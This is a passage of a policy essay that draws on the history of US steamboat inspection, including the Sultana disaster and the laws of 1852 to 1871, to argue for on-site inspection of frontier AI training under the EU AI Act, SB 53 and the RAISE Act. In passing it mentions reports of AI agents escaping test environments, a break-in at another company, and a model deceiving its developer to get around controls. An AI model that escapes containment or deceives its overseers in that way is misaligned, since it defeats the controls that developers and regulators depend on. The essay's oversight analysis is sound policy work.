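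New York had different problems. In July 1853 *Scientific American* complained in an article called *Steamboat Inspectors* that most of the district's boats still fell short of the law, five months after it took effect there, and that the inspectors had been "too free and easy" with owners. The inspectors said they needed more staff. Three weeks later, after a visit from Charles Copeland, the chief inspector, the magazine ran a second article with the same title. Copeland blamed other officials for not supplying proper instruments. The July article had named the wrong man as chief inspector, so it may not have been well informed. The shortage of instruments is easier to believe, since Alfred Guthrie had reported one from Chicago that April.

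The law held individual inspectors accountable. They had to report twice a year on every steamer they had boarded, and one who neglected to enforce the law could lose his post and pay a $100 penalty. But nobody in Washington ran the system as a whole. Voulgaris quotes a Treasury agent who complained in 1855 that a body with nine heads was as much a monster as a body with none.

After an accident, the inspectors' main power was to revoke licences. When the *Ocean Spray* was lost in 1858, a correspondent complained in Scientific American's *The Recent Steamboat Explosions* that the inspectors had reported promptly but said only that they had revoked the engineer's licence.

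The inspectors also had no authority over many boats. The engineer who wrote in August 1853 had been in Washington when the law passed. He said that its drafters had wanted to include ferries and canal boats but gave up because opposition from "Mr. Vanderbilt and others" made it doubtful that any bill would pass. Newspapers later blamed the inspectors for explosions on towboats they had no right to inspect. In June 1864 Congress closed part of this gap with *An Act to create an additional Supervising Inspector of Steamboats*, which extended inspection and licensing to ferries, tugs, towboats and canal boats in interstate or foreign trade.

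### The *Sultana*

At about 2 a.m. on 27 April 1865, three of the *Sultana*'s four boilers exploded seven miles upriver from Memphis. The boat was carrying more than 2,000 people, most of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prisons. It burned within minutes, and the disaster was the deadliest in American maritime history.

The *Sultana* passed inspection in St. Louis 15 days before it exploded. J. J. Witzig, the district's supervising inspector, described that inspection in a report reprinted in US Deadly Events' *1865 — April 27, Steam Sultana explodes/burns, Miss. River, Redman Point, AR*. The boilers were 46 inches across, with iron 17/48 of an inch thick. The local inspectors tested them at 210 psi and allowed a working pressure of 145 psi.

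Scaling the law's standard boiler to these dimensions gives a slightly lower limit:

110 × (42 ÷ 46) × (0.354 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 142 psi

The test pressure was also a little low, since one and a half times 145 psi is about 218 psi. These were small departures from the rules. The figures show that the St. Louis inspectors used a sliding scale and did not treat 110 psi as an absolute ceiling.

One boiler began to leak on the way back from New Orleans. R. G. Taylor, a boilermaker at Vicksburg, found two of its iron sheets badly bulged and wanted to repair it properly. ASME's *The Greatest Maritime Disaster in U.S. History* explains that the captain was short of money and did not want to wait three or four days for a replacement boiler. Taylor instead riveted on a patch 26 by 11 inches and only a quarter of an inch thick, without being allowed to hammer the bulge flat first. Witzig calculated that the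 legal limit for the patched boiler was 100.43 psi, but the boat left Vicksburg at its usual speed, and presumably its usual pressure.

Witzig blamed the explosion on the repair and on the boilers' design. Each boiler had 24 narrow flues set in a zigzag, which trapped river mud and let the iron overheat. The patch's thinness alone does not explain the explosion. At 145 psi, the stress on quarter-inch iron in a boiler of that diameter is 13,340 pounds per square inch, slightly less than the law's standard boiler had to withstand in its yearly test. A sound patch on sound iron should have held, but the iron around this one was already damaged.

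Others disagreed about the cause. An army inquiry under General William Hoffman found no evidence that the patch was responsible and reached no firm conclusion. A separate military commission blamed low water, although the second engineer had said before he died that the boilers were full.

The overloading is better documented. The *Sultana*'s certificate allowed 376 passengers, but the army put about 2,000 soldiers on board. It was paying steamboat owners $5 for each enlisted man and $10 for each officer. The *Pauline Carroll*, a boat of the same size, was moored alongside and left with 17 passengers. According to Hoffman, two of the officers in charge refused to divide the men between the boats because they had heard that someone was offering bribes to send soldiers on the *Pauline Carroll*, and they thought they were resisting a fraud.

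Under the 1852 law, anyone could sue the captain or owners of an overloaded boat for the fare plus $10 for each passenger above the certified number. The *Sultana* carried roughly 1,800 too many passengers at a fare of $5, so its owners could have owed about $27,000, nearly half the cost of the boat. But Witzig wrote that the authorities had set the passenger limits aside during the war, and that "civil officers had to be silent".

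The law also required captains to keep a correct list of passengers. The army let the soldiers board before it had finished its own lists, which is one reason nobody knows how many died. Hoffman counted 1,238 deaths, and the customs service counted 1,547. The Civil War Monitor gives 1,700 to 1,750, and US Deadly Events gives 1,538 to 1,947. Other estimates range from 1,164 to 2,300.

Vicksburg had no local board, and no inspector saw the *Sultana*'s boiler after the repair. The 1864 act provided for two inspectors at Memphis, at $700 a year each, but Witzig says no board existed there when the boat stopped for several hours on its last evening. That left the first engineer, Nathan Wintringer, who was supposed to report serious damage to the inspectors as soon as he could but had agreed to the patch. The inspectors revoked his licence, but he was later cleared, and an army officer's conviction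 for overloading the boat was overturned.

### From the *Sultana* to the law of 1871

In July 1866 Congress passed *An Act further to provide for the Safety of the Lives of Passengers*. It brought freight boats under inspection and capped every boiler's working pressure at 150 psi. Every steamer needed at least one extra safety valve, set no more than 2 psi above its working pressure and locked by the inspector. Congress also barred members of associations of pilots, engineers, captains or owners from serving as inspectors.

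The larger reorganisation came in February 1871, with *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life*. The act put a supervising inspector-general, paid $3,500 a year, in charge of the service and required him to make enforcement uniform. The supervisors' joint rules had the force of law once the Secretary of the Treasury approved them. Supervisors' pay rose to $3,000, twice the 1852 figure, and local inspectors earned at least $800.

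The 1871 law also tightened the rules on conflicts of interest. It barred anyone with a financial stake in a steamboat, or in a patent on a gauge, lifeboat or other equipment the law required, from being an inspector. An inspector whose fraud, misconduct or violation of the law caused a death was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years' hard labour.

Boats had to carry a new instrument that is especially relevant to AI, a "steam register" that recorded each time the pressure went above the limit and the highest point it reached. Inspectors locked it so the crew could not touch it. Unlike an ordinary gauge, which was useful only to someone looking at it, the register let an inspector learn what had happened while he was away. Congress required the supervisors to approve each design before use, but writing the device into law did not prove that it worked well.

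Better organisation did not guarantee good inspections. In June 1904 the excursion steamer *General Slocum* caught fire in New York and more than 1,000 people died. According to Voulgaris, the ship had passed a safety inspection a month earlier, though it should have failed. President Theodore Roosevelt dismissed the inspectors involved.

### What AI law allows

None of the main European and American laws on frontier AI gives officials a steamboat inspector's right to inspect on site, though the European Union's AI Act comes closest.

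Under the AI Act, a developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The 52-day run described earlier, which uses 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, would pass the threshold on day 29. A developer who had planned the run would know this before it began, so the notice should arrive before training is far along. The Commission would then know that the model exists, but the notice does not let anyone examine it.

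The Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the model and its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale, order its withdrawal, or fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Whether these powers cover a model still in training is disputed. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. But it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use.

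This dispute could soon matter because the Commission reportedly plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that escaped from test environments. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the research exemption covered such testing. Their argument is strongest for a model that the company never releases. It is weaker for one that later goes on sale, because the developer then has to show that it dealt with risks from development. The exemption is also hard to apply to a break-in at another company, because the effects were not confined to the laboratory.

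California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. All of them must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, by default every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. The law does not give officials a right to enter company premises or test models.

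The definition of an incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A break-in that harmed only computers would have to qualify on other grounds. It could qualify, for example, if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and had made a catastrophe materially more likely. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, or 0.002 per cent of the revenue in the example above.

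New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it relies on disclosure and does not station anyone at a training run. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

The US government came closest to monitoring training in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report planned and current training runs above 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected their models' weights and what their safety tests had found. Owners of computing clusters had to declare any with a theoretical speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach 10²⁶ in under 12 days. The order required reports but did not create inspectors. President Trump revoked it on his first day back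 in office, in January 2025.

Federal policy has since focused more on limiting state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, so overriding the laws in California and New York would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

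| Law | What officials receive | Can they look during training? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice at 10²⁵ operations; reports of serious incidents | Disputed, because of the research exemption |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Reports on planned and current runs, security and test results | No |

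### Institutes, auditors and resident inspectors

Government institutes already have some of the necessary skills. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models by agreement with the companies, often shortly before release. Their staff can work with classified information, which matters when a test concerns biological weapons or cyberattacks. To inspect training, they would need checkpoints, the developer's logs, and versions of the model without its usual refusals. They would also need a legal right to all three, because a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement.

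Pay is a problem for them, as it was for the inspector in Norfolk. In 2025 the UK institute advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, while leading AI companies offered experienced researchers several times as much. Higher salaries would help, and a government could fund them by charging developers a fee, as the 1852 law charged steamboat owners.

Third-party auditors can pay more and hire faster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that such auditors use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. An auditor at the lowest level could rely largely on documents and interviews, but one at the highest would need something closer to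 Shavit's tamper-resistant chip records.

The weakness of private auditing is that the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Steamboat owners under the 1838 law could similarly seek out a lenient inspector. Donations can replace the company's fees, but the auditor still needs the company's permission to return. A public body could reduce both problems by assigning auditors to developers and paying the auditors from a common fund. It could also stop a developer that fails an audit from going to a second auditor, as the 1852 law stopped steamboat owners from going to a second inspection board.

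Resident inspectors would be on site when something changed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally kept at least two at each nuclear power site. Its rules give them the same access as regular employees and forbid plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The commission normally moves inspectors after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

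Resident inspectors suit AI development because a model changes constantly. The *Sultana*'s certificate was out of date within two weeks, and a frontier model can gain a new ability between checkpoints. A resident could read training logs, attend safety meetings, watch the company's internal monitors and ask for a test when something looked odd. If ten developers each had four residents, the programme would need only 40 people, fewer than the local inspectors of 1852.

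A resident inspector would fit less naturally in a data centre than in a reactor, because staff may direct a run from another city and the useful evidence is mostly on their screens. Residents would need accounts on the company's systems, and each account would give spies another way to steal the weights. To limit that risk, residents could work only on the company's machines and take away notes but no copies. Even so, a company might reasonably worry about inspectors who later went to work for a rival.

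Inspectors' conflicts of interest would be harder to police than in 1871. Many of the people who understand frontier training have worked for the companies that do it, and some still own shares worth more than a government career would pay. Rules modelled on the steamboat laws would require inspectors to sell those shares and would disqualify anyone who sold testing tools that the law required. A government that applied these rules strictly might struggle to find enough inspectors.

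Inspectors would also need power to act. A steamboat could not legally carry passengers without a certificate, so a refusal hurt the owner at once. An AI inspector might be able to order more tests, limit a model's internet access, or pause a run for a few days while a senior official reviewed the case. A pause need not destroy any work, since the developer can restart from a checkpoint, but idle chips are expensive. A right of appeal like the steamboat captain's would be a sensible protection for developers, provided the run stayed paused during the appeal.

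### Should AI staff need licences?

A licensed steamboat engineer had to report defects to the inspectors, and he also had some power to stop the boat. On a river steamer, if the engineer on watch thought that damaged machinery made it unsafe to continue, the boat had to moor. The captain could overrule him, but then the captain and owners were liable for any resulting injury to passengers, however careful they had been.

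AI law mostly protects people who choose to report problems. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who work on critical safety risks for telling the authorities about a serious danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response. The European Commission's AI Office opened its own anonymous channel in November 2025. But neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires employees to report the problems they notice.

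A duty to report could make speaking up easier. An engineer who says "I had to, or I would lose my licence" looks less disloyal than one who volunteers the information. The duty also applies to people who would never think of themselves as whistleblowers. But Wintringer's case shows its limits. He went along with a bad repair under pressure from a captain who wanted to leave, and the penalty came only after the explosion.

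Because no one person monitors a whole frontier run, a government would have to license a few people with defined responsibilities, such as the head of a training run, the head of security, and whoever approves the model for internal use. Similarly, the people at a nuclear reactor's controls hold individual federal licences, which last six years and require an examination and regular retraining.

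An AI examination would have no settled body of knowledge to cover, but the steamboat inspectors had no standard examination either. An early AI licence might test little more than the reporting rules and emergency procedures. Its main value would be to make a named person answerable for telling inspectors the truth.

Licences can also give their holders too much power. In 1866 the U.S. Congress set a $300 fine for licensed engineers and pilots who unreasonably refused to serve. The same penalty applied to pilots who would not let learners into the pilot-house, which suggests that some were trying to keep newcomers out of the trade. If only a few dozen people could legally run frontier training, they or their employers might do the same. A government could lower this risk by keeping the examination open to anyone and licensing only a few roles.

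### Foreign developers and open-weight models

The 1852 law exempted foreign vessels, and the U.S. Congress kept the exemption in 1871. It mattered little on the western rivers, where the boats were American and had to land at American ports. A similar exemption would matter more for AI, because a developer can train a model in one country and sell it everywhere else without sending anything through a port.

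The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it trained the model, and developers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. A company that wants European customers therefore has a reason to cooperate, much as steamboat owners did because they needed papers from the customs office. But the Commission cannot send inspectors into a data centre in China or the United States without that country's consent. Inspection there would need an agreement between governments, of the kind Baker and colleagues describe.

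Open-weight models are harder to regulate. The AI Act covers them, and its exemptions for open-source developers do not apply to models with systemic risk, but an order to withdraw a model cannot recover copies of weights that are already public. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 6 × 10²⁴, and removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that.

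The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, trailed them by about six. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. Both comparisons leave out stronger models that companies have not released, so the gap between open models and the models an inspector would see in training is probably longer.

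If American inspectors stopped a dangerous model at one company, an open model with similar abilities might appear within the year. That weakens the case for using inspection to keep an ability out of the world permanently, but it strengthens the case for inspecting early. An inspector who found during training that a model could break into a common type of server could warn the people who maintain it, giving them some months to fix the flaw before anyone could download a model able to exploit it.
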